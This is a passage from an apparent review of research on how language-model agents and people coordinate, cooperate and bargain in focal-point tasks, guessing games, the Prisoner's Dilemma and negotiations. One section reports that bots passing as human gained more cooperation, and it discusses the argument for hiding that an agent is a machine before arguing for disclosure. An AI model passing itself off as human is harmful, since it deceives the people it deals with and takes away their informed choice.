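One type of simulated human knows the payoffs and assumes that the other player will always respond in the best way to its choice, so it picks its own favourite option and expects the other to follow. When two of this type play each other, neither ever gives way and both earn nothing. Real people often take turns, so this result mainly reflects the programmed assumption. A second type learns from experience, and it never scored higher than an opponent of a different type. Waldner and colleagues say that they do not aim to predict how people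 and AI will behave.

### Measuring agreement on the obvious answer

Turn-taking depends on a history that both players can see. Players meeting for the first time have no history, so they must rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to both. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier study of around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own set of 14 questions. People answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner who is also trying to coordinate.

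The researchers measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1), summed over the options.

One Nottingham question has five options: Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Suppose six out of ten people choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Sunday night. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90 = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2. On this scale, random answers average 1 and complete agreement on this question scores 5.

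The table gives average normalised scores for people and two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The "culture" columns show scores with a prompt described below.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
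| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

People agreed only slightly more often than chance when they were free to pick anything, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed almost as often when they had no reason to as when they were trying to coordinate, so their scores come more from similar habits than from thinking about a partner.

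Those habits are less useful when the partner is a different kind of model. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from seven models in three families, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions.

### The questions that separated people from models

The gaps were largest on questions where the obvious answer depends on what people enjoy or want. On two of these questions, the researchers also tried a "saliency" prompt that recommended choosing the option most different from the rest.

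| Options | People's main choice | Models' main choice | Models' main choice with the saliency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | The first in the list | Ontario |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Chocolate | Nothing |

Ontario is the only option outside the United States, and winning nothing is the only option that isn't a prize. The saliency prompt brought the models' normalised score on the first question to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. Their score on the second rose from 2.71 to 3.25, compared with 4.33 for people. But the models agreed on different answers from the ones people chose, so a model that picked Ontario would fail to coordinate with a person who picked Florida, even if it reliably matched other models.

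Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people asked to guess a partner's choice said 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which few people would notice.

### More reasoning or a cultural prompt

OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models let users set how much the models reason, but more reasoning did not clearly improve results. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so choosing the first one could not help two players who saw them in different orders.

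This is consistent with the success of the predict-first prompt. In the repeated game, GPT-4 could see from earlier rounds what its partner was doing and only had to use that information. A single question provides no such evidence, and thinking longer can produce more reasons to choose different options.

Aharon and colleagues had more success with the culture prompt. For the coordination task, they told the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. They then asked for the option they would both like as people from that place. Nearly every answer to the question about times of the week became Saturday night, with a normalised score of 4.74. The prompt did not help with Florida.

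Extra knowledge about a place can also mislead. With the culture prompt and a high reasoning setting, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. Asked about colours, it chose red, the club's colour. Both are reasonable associations with Nottingham, but a resident trying to match a stranger's answer might well choose something simpler.

The culture prompt also changed the description of the partner. The ordinary prompt said that the partner was another language model, so it was sensible to give an answer that only models would choose. In a separate experiment, reported in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were playing either an identical copy or "another person". This had a sizeable effect on what the models wrote about their partner but little effect on the outcomes.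 The result suggests that naming a human partner would not have been enough to change the answers, and that the description of a particular place and its people may explain most of the change.

Aharon and colleagues tested a more practical version of the problem on records of 65 missing hikers. A model was given a map of the area where each search began and had to predict where rescuers found the person. The best prompt about human movement and landmarks reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all cases. In the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere that stood out on the map, it reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. A search team could not choose to use the prompt only in those cases, because identifying them required knowing where the hiker was.

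### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Ballestero and colleagues measured how much models resemble one another by giving 301 people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world. The table shows how often two people, or two independent copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
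| Give the same answer as the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Give a different answer from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies of the same model, but more often than pairs of people. Similarity helps agents make the same choice, but it hurts when they need to make different ones. After a dropped phone call, for example, two agents that reason identically may both call back.

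High agreement within each group is a poor guide to how often a person and a model will match. In the invented example about times of the week, suppose that ten copies of a model all choose Friday lunchtime. They always match one another, but they match a randomly chosen person only 30 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people match 40 percent of the time, so replacing one of them with the model makes a match less likely.

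Aharon and colleagues came closest to measuring this by combining recorded human answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. With the ordinary prompt, the combined group's normalised score was lower than that of people alone by 0.87 on the Nottingham coordination task and 0.54 on the Amsterdam task. With the culture prompt, these gaps shrank to 0.49 and 0.09.

A rough calculation shows what the Nottingham figures imply for a person paired with the model. Suppose that half the combined answers came from people and half from the model. Two answers drawn at random then both come from people a quarter of the time, both from the model a quarter of the time, and one from each half of the time. People alone scored about 2.18, so the combined score was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. If *M* is the model's score with itself and *X* is the score of a mixed pair,

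1.31 = 2.18/4 + *M*/4 + *X*/2.

The model's answers must, on average, agree with one another at least as often as random answers would, so *M* is at least about 1. *X* is therefore at most about 1.03, which means a person and the model would match at most about as often as if one of them had answered at random. The same calculation for the culture prompt gives a maximum of about 1.79, still below the 2.18 that people achieve together.

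Designers can use recorded answers to calculate how often a person and the model would choose the same option. For each option, they multiply the share of people who chose it by the share of the model's answers that chose it, then add up the results. This is cheaper than a live trial, and it would reveal a model that agrees with its copies on Ontario but not with people. The people in the recordings need to resemble the ones the agent will meet, since an answer that is obvious in Nottingham may not be obvious elsewhere.

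### The Bargaining Table

Models did better with human data in a game where the board suggests an answer. In the Bargaining Table, the blue and orange players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to blue or orange. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20 percent of that value.

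On one board, the discs closer to blue are worth 6 points in total, as are those closer to orange. If both players assign each disc to the nearer square, each earns 6. If blue claims everything while orange still assigns discs by distance, they disagree about discs worth 6 and each loses 1.2 points, so blue ends up with 4.8 and orange with −1.2. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4.

Aharon and colleagues combined the larger GPT-oss model's choices with choices recorded from students for a 2020 study. The table compares the model with other blue players, and the orange players are always students. Scores are totals across ten boards.

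| Blue player | Blue's score | Orange's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

Both players did better when the model played blue than when another student did, though a one-line rule about distance did better still. The greedy program earned the most for itself because students gave up some discs that it claimed, but the students ended with a loss. Telling the model to maximise its own payoff did not make it play like the greedy program. Its average score fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3, and the students' score barely changed.

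Model size mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, the smaller GPT-oss model scored about the same as the larger one, but the students' average fell from 32.0 with the larger model to 18.8 with the smaller. A developer who looked only at the agent's score would have missed this difference.

The students were not playing with a language model, and people may choose differently when they know their partner is a machine.

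## The number-guessing game: what people expect from a machine

Someone who knows that the other players are machines has to predict what the machines will do, often with very little information. Economists can study such predictions with a number-guessing game, usually called the beauty contest after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to newspaper competitions. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize, which is shared if there is a tie. No number is worth more than another in itself, so a player's choice depends almost entirely on what they expect the others to pick.

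### The reasoning that leads to zero

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and naming a higher number never helps. If every player sees this, nobody names more than 66.7, and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, 19.8 and 13.2, and eventually to zero. Everyone naming zero is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one if the rules allow fractions. With whole numbers, everyone naming 1 is also an equilibrium in groups of four or more, but this makes little practical difference.

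In the corridor game, the walkers could choose between two equally good equilibria. The number-guessing game has practically one, and the difficulty is guessing whether the other players will play it.

People usually don't choose zero. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students' guesses averaged 36.7. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody in Nagel's sessions chose zero and only 6 percent went below 10. A common explanation is that people reason for only a few steps. Players who don't think about the others might name any number, so their guesses average 50. A player who expects this names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. One who expects 33.3 names 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. Most people stop after one or two steps.

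People may stop short of zero because the reasoning is hard. In a two-player version, zero never loses, because two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. Yet in a 2008 experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of the audience at conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose zero.

But a player who can reason all the way to zero may have good reason to stop early. In a large group that averages 36.7, the target is about 24.5, so zero is a bad guess. The winner is usually someone who reasons roughly one step further than the rest. When groups play repeatedly and learn the results, their guesses fall towards zero.

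### The same students against people and machines

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used the game to test whether people expect language models to play differently from other people. In April 2024, 72 students played in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, and saw the results only at the end.

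| | Against people | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 29 | 23 |
| Average without the zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |
| Share of students naming zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

The difference between the averages was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), and the extra zeros account for a little under half of it. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the others guessed higher, but only by 7.3 points on average, so the students differed in what they expected machines to do.

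Eleven students named zero against the models. Six said the models could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. This is odd, because the prize stays at £3 however the players coordinate, and three players who all named 25 would share it just as well.

Twelve students had passed three checks of strategic skill, one of which was naming zero in a two-player game. They seem to have been more likely than the other students to name zero against the models, but the paper's counts for this group are inconsistent, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

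The order of play is a larger problem. Every student faced people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, the matching game against people came fourth or fifth in a series of six, so students had time to learn before it. In the other session it came first. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.153). The share of zeros still rises from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but that rise narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.066). Having half the students play the models first would have helped to show whether practice explains the difference. The instructions also described the opponents as "advanced" language models, which may have encouraged students to expect a lot of them.

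ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 had both answered 50, the number to expect from players who do no strategic reasoning. The target would be 50 only if the average guess were 75. ChatGPT justified its answer by referring to the centipede game, which is a different game.

### What the false belief cost

A student who expects both machines to name zero, and names zero too, expects to win a third of the £3 prize, or £1. The machines actually name 50, so the target is 2/3 × (0 + 50 + 50)/3 = 22.2. Zero is 22.2 away from the target and 50 is 27.8 away, so the student wins all £3. The student's loss is therefore £1 − £3 = −£2, which is a gain of £2.

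With eight machines at 50, the target is 2/3 × 400/9 = 29.6, and the student who names zero loses.

| Machines naming 50 | Target if the person names 0 | Miss by 0 | Miss by 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 | The person wins |
| 3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | All four tie |
| 8 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 20.4 | The machines win |

In the group of nine, the student expected a ninth of the £3 prize, about 33 pence, but got nothing. Any whole number from 11 to 49 would have won the full £3.

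In a group of three, if both machines name the same number, the lower number wins, just as it does with two players. If the machines name *a* and the person names *x*, the target is (4*a* + 2*x*)/9, which is always below the midpoint (*a* + *x*)/2 unless everyone names zero. Zero was therefore a safe choice for any student who expected the two models to agree, whatever number they agreed on, although this is not among the reasons that Barak and Costa-Gomes report. If the machines disagree, zero can lose. For example, if the student names zero and the machines name 20 and 50, the target is 15.6 and the machine that named 20 wins.

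The experiment could show that students held a false belief, but that belief could not make them do worse in the game. A developer who tested two such agents with one person would see no harm, and might be surprised by the results with eight.

### Later models guess lower

Newer models have largely stopped answering 50. Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, under the conditions of earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model in each condition. In Nagel's setting, where people had averaged 36.73, the models averaged between 2.80 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 22.24 (GPT-4o mini). However, both GPT models chose slightly higher numbers against an audience of game theorists than the real audience had. In the two-player game, none of the models' explanations identified zero as the choice that is safe whatever the opponent picks.

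Alekseenko and colleagues describe the lower guesses as more sophisticated, but a lower guess can be further from the target. If Llama joined 17 students who averaged 36.73 and guessed 2.80, the target would be 23.2 and Llama would miss it by more than 20. GPT-4o mini, guessing 22.24 in Llama's place, would miss by less than 2. The test was partly role-play, because the prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents.

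Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, varied the description of the opponents. In October 2025, 28 models each played 50 times against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the models clearly responded to the change in opponent, typically guessing 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Kim calls this self-awareness. A change in the prompt's wording is weak evidence for that, but the guesses do show that these models choose lower numbers when the prompt describes the opponents as AI. GPT-3.5 answered 50 in all three cases, even when told to think step by step, so the shift seems to have come with newer models and not just with a better prompt.

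The students who chose zero in 2024 were therefore wrong about the models they faced, but they would have been right about many of the models available eighteen months later. People are now more likely to lose by making the opposite mistake. Someone who remembers the old models and expects two answers of 50 might choose 28 or 29, which would be almost exactly on target if both models did answer 50. If both choose zero instead, any other number loses, and the person can get at most a third of the prize, by also choosing zero.

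Some models guess higher than people do. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found model agents that reasoned for at most one step, less than people typically do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.4 almost every time, which is higher than the human average. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged about 0.9 when Teo compressed it to four bits per parameter and 44.5 at eight bits. Someone told only that the opponent is a language model can't tell which of these results to expect.

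The best way to check a model's guess is to see whether it wins against numbers chosen by real people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes such a test, built on records of people playing the game online.

People do not always adjust to machines, either. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments in which more than 200 people each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. People faced only each other in one tournament, a few language models as well in another, and equal numbers of people and models in the last. People hardly changed their strategies between tournaments, and they outperformed the models. The opponents' identity may have mattered less because this game has no obvious "rational" answer to expect from a machine. Some entrants may also not have bothered to work out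 three different strategies, since they could submit all three by the same deadline and were playing for prizes such as a signed book.

### Cooperating with a partner known to be a machine

Expecting machines to cooperate makes more sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation can leave both players better off. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the models tested cooperated more than people did in both conditions.

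Cooperation between a person and a machine still depends on the person cooperating in return. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) paired 698 people with either another person or a bot for at least 50 rounds. The bot was a learning algorithm, not a language model, and could not talk. About half the participants received true information about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and the rest received false information, which separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label.

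Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real people did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. Labeling a partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the label was true, and eliminated the bots' advantage. The effect was not significant in the first round but was by the second, even after a partner had cooperated, and it persisted over 50 rounds. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference.

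The bots adjusted too, each keeping a running estimate of its expected payoff that started at the level of mutual cooperation. This estimate fell further when people knew they were facing a bot, and bots with lower estimates made less effort to establish cooperation. As in the stag hunt, doubt on one side gave the other side less reason to cooperate.

Labels still affect how people play against language models. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds each against opponents labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the label significantly affected most measures of cooperation.

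A larger experiment suggests that conversation can do what advice could not. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, recruited 234 participants, most of whom played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. After every round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points a round and mutual betrayal paid 17. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner got 37, and the partner got nothing.

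This repeated game has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so what people expect of the machine matters. A participant might compare two simple plans: always betray, or cooperate until the partner betrays and then betray for good. Suppose the model follows the cooperative plan with probability *p* and otherwise always betrays. Over the five rounds that a game lasts on average, the expected points are

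cooperative plan: 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*)

always betray: 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*).

The cooperative plan is better if *p* is above 17/62, or about 27 percent. In games without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation at least 98 percent of the time, but people did so only 50 to 65 percent of the time. Two players who betray each other throughout average 85 points each, while they would have gotten 150 by cooperating.

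Over all rounds, participants cooperated 49 percent of the time without chat. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent, and one before every round raised it to 85 percent. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model before every round, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

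In this experiment, people who could talk to a machine cooperated with it at least as much as with a person. We don't know whether they would have cooperated less with a silent machine than with a silent person, because no two people played without chat. The comparison between human and machine partners is also imperfect because the two groups played at different universities, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other.

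### The case for disclosing anyway

The 2019 result gives designers a reason to hide that an agent is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. If people accept not knowing whom they are hiring because it leads to better choices, they might also accept not knowing whether a partner is a machine. But the researchers insist that the people who would be deceived should decide, since taking that choice from them would violate their autonomy and dignity.

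An agent cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Responding to the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued for a default "right to know", at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and easily lost in the pursuit of efficiency.

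There are also practical reasons not to hide the machine. In the 2019 experiment, people also cooperated less with human partners whom they believed to be bots. If concealment became common and people knew it, they might suspect every partner of being a bot and cooperate less with humans too. Hiding the machine also deprives people of useful information, because a player who thinks the two other numbers come from students has no reason to expect two zeros.

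The penalty for disclosing that an agent is a machine can also vary. The ten-point penalty applied to silent bots. The participants in 2026 also knew from the start that they were playing against a machine, but the chat let them hear what it intended to do, and it usually did what it said. If an agent cannot talk, its developer could publish how it has played before. In the guessing game, a record of the agent's last hundred numbers would be far more useful to a person than the words "advanced language model".

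## Bargaining: agents with different ideas of a fair split

Publishing an agent's record helps people predict what it will do, but being able to predict an agent isn't enough to reach a deal with it. Two negotiators who know each other's payoffs exactly can still fail to agree because each considers a different split fair. If both are AI agents, they may have learned their ideas of fairness from different developers who never compared those ideas.

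### One game, several fair answers

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with an uneven version of Battle of the Sexes. A Bach lover and a Stravinsky lover each choose a concert, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Stravinsky lover picks Bach | Stravinsky lover picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
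| **Bach lover picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach lover picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, and moving from either one to the other makes one player worse off. To choose between them, a designer can use a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for both players together. Three common welfare functions do not all rank these two equilibria the same way.

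| | Bach lover | Stravinsky lover | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both pick Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the total picks Bach, while protecting the worse-off player picks Stravinsky. The Nash product multiplies what each player gains compared with having no deal. It rates the two concerts equally but favours tossing a coin that both players can see. If the coin selects Bach with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and their product is

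(2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/2.

All three functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players does not change the score. But suppose one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect the worse-off player. The first agent picks Bach, the second picks Stravinsky, and both owners get nothing. This can happen even if neither agent is selfish. If the second agent represents the Bach lover, each agent picks the concert that the other's owner prefers, and both owners still get nothing.

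Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have separately trained their agents on conflicting welfare functions. This disagreement doesn't arise in some bargaining problems. If Bach gave the two players 3 and 2 and Stravinsky gave them 2 and 3, every impartial welfare function would select a fair coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If one agreement gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial function would select the latter, although the second player would prefer it.

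Agents can also clash because their developers measure payoffs in different units. Suppose the Stravinsky lover's developer uses a scale that triples that player's payoffs. Bach then gives payoffs of 4 and 3, and Stravinsky gives 2 and 6. Stravinsky now has the higher total, by 8 to 7, and Bach has the higher minimum payoff, by 3 to 2, although nothing about the players has changed. Two developers could therefore both decide to maximise the total and still train incompatible agents. Maximising the Nash product avoids this problem, because the fair coin has the highest product on either scale.

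### How separately trained agents fail

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated games. Two of them have one obvious way to cooperate:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Any coin earns its finder 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. They do best together if each collects only their own.

The other two are bargaining problems:

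- The concert game.
- An asymmetric Coin Game with two coins on the grid at a time. The players can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. The disagreement coin is for one player alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total, but a welfare function that penalises inequality lets the player who gains less take a disagreement coin now and then.

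The researchers used two training methods. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for how one agent's changes will affect what the other learns, and has no explicit welfare function. The second is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns both a punishment policy and a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and it switches to punishment when its counterpart appears to cheat.

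Scoring the results with a single welfare function would have taken sides, so the researchers gave each pair the best score that any of the functions in the experiment allowed:

score = the largest value, over the functions *w*, of (*w*(result) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best) − *w*(failure)).

A pair scores 1 if its result is ideal under at least one function, and 0 if it does no better than failed cooperation.

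In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents shared a welfare function and generally fell sharply when they did not. LOLA was an exception in the asymmetric Coin Game because its runs mostly learned fairly equal splits, which left them less to disagree about. But in the concert game, separate LOLA runs settled on different agreements and failed when paired, even though they had been given no norm to follow.

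In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents did not treat a mismatch as cheating, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept failing to coordinate. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they mistook a counterpart's attempt at a fairer split for cheating and punished it.

These tests show how mismatched agents fail, but they don't measure how often developers would produce a mismatched pair. The researchers chose the conflicting welfare functions themselves and discarded some runs, including ones where agents trained to maximise the total learned the equal split instead.

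### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, either at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the counterpart seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set.
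3. If the counterpart seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it.

Agents avoid punishing each other over a dispute about fairness if they check for disagreement before they check for cheating. In the concert game, suppose both agents accept either concert, pick at random and notice a mismatch after one round. They match with probability 1/2 each time, so on average they lose only one round before they agree.

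The table gives scores in the asymmetric Coin Game. "Equality" here means the total minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts total | Second player accepts equality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making the second player flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. With the roles reversed, the same two welfare functions scored 0.92 without any flexibility, possibly because conflict starts only when the player who gains less claims compensation and the other refuses it. If the player who gains less aims to maximise the total instead, it never makes the claim, so there is nothing to punish.

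Flexibility has a price, because a flexible agent ends up following whatever norm a stubborn counterpart insists on. Leaving out the rounds spent finding a match, the owners in the concert game can expect these average payoffs:

| | Stravinsky lover's agent is flexible | Stravinsky lover's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Bach lover's agent insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

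The owners' choice of agents is a game of Chicken. Each owner does best with an insistent agent if the other owner's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other owner's agent is insistent. The owners, like their agents, therefore face an equilibrium selection problem.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn about a similar contest to send the tougher negotiator. People have long gained an advantage by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. They can shape a human negotiator's preferences only to a limited extent, but they can in principle choose an AI agent's quite freely. If both sides choose very tough agents, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

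The trade-off is not specific to this algorithm. Suppose the Bach lover's agent plays its part in a Bach equilibrium while the Stravinsky lover's agent plays its part in a Stravinsky equilibrium. The best either agent can do against the other's strategy is give in, which would get the Bach lover's agent 2 and the Stravinsky lover's agent 1. They therefore cannot get more than 2 and 1 respectively, even if they can communicate. To do better, at least one agent has to depart from its equilibrium strategy, and a counterpart can exploit that. Stastny and colleagues also show that strategies with permanent punishments can do much worse than this, because the agents end up punishing each other indefinitely.

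The experiments had no human players, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's payoffs. Real negotiators often hide their payoffs, which makes it harder to tell a principled refusal from greed.

### Agreeing on a procedure beforehand

Jesse Clifton had already made a broader version of the argument in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020). Clifton treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game. Even if every developer trains a fair agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, the strategies may belong to different equilibria and do very badly together. Testing each agent on its own cannot rule this out, because whether it behaves safely depends on the agents it meets.

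Agents can also clash because their priors, the probabilities they start from, differ. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out. A target that thinks the threatener is committed with probability *p* expects to lose 10*p* by refusing, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.2. A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in.

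Suppose the threatener thinks that the target's *p* is 0.5, when it is really 0.1. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out, which is the worst result for both. If they had used the same probability and known it, either the threatener would not have made the threat or the target would have given in. A common prior therefore prevents this outcome, but the threatener can still extort the target.

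Clifton suggests developers could build one agent together or choose a compatible set of agents. If that is too ambitious, they could at least agree on procedures for the highest-stakes encounters, including a way to derive a common probability from evidence both agents have seen. Asking the agents for their own estimates might not work, since the target of a threat has a reason to understate how credible it finds it.

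Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter and had worked on the 2019 Overcooked experiments, objected in the discussion of the post that developers who can coordinate that closely could just deploy one agent. Even if they had to deploy two, he argued, they could make the agents' priors and equilibria match exactly. He saw the main difficulty as an agent possibly not knowing who its partner is.

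Another participant replied that there are good reasons to have several agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Developers may also agree on much less than their agents will need, so an agent can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it in a situation that nobody discussed.

Shah's objection is convincing when a few developers know which agents will meet, measure payoffs the same way and can check that everyone keeps to the agreement. Two companies whose agents will negotiate a single supply contract could probably meet these conditions. The reply is stronger when agents deal with strangers, because no developer can consult everyone whose agent might appear next year, and when developers are rivals, because each wants the common rule to favour its own side. Even rivals have some reason to try to agree on a rule in advance, because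 they can take months over a disagreement that their agents might have to settle in seconds.

### People, language models and a trading program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared how 216 people, two language models and a specialised program bargained under the same rules. Google DeepMind, where several of the researchers work, published the study in March 2026.

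Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Over nine turns, each player makes three offers, which the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to trade. The human players received a $4 fee plus their gains from one of their two games.

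Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but one values blue chips at 20 cents and the other values them at 90 cents. If the first player sells the second two blue chips for two green ones, the seller gains 60 cents and the buyer gains 80. If the seller demands and gets three green chips instead, the seller gains $1.10 and the buyer gains 30 cents. Players can count the chips but cannot see each other's gains, so trading one for one is an easy standard of fairness.

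The specialised program, a Bayesian agent, tracks the probability of each value the other players might have. After every reply, it rules out values that do not fit. It offers the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming the others will accept anything that leaves them better off. The table shows the share of the greatest possible gains that each type of group achieved.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
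|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o and people did not differ significantly in any version of the game. The Bayesian agents clearly beat people when the game had three or four colours, but not when it had two (*p* = 0.65).

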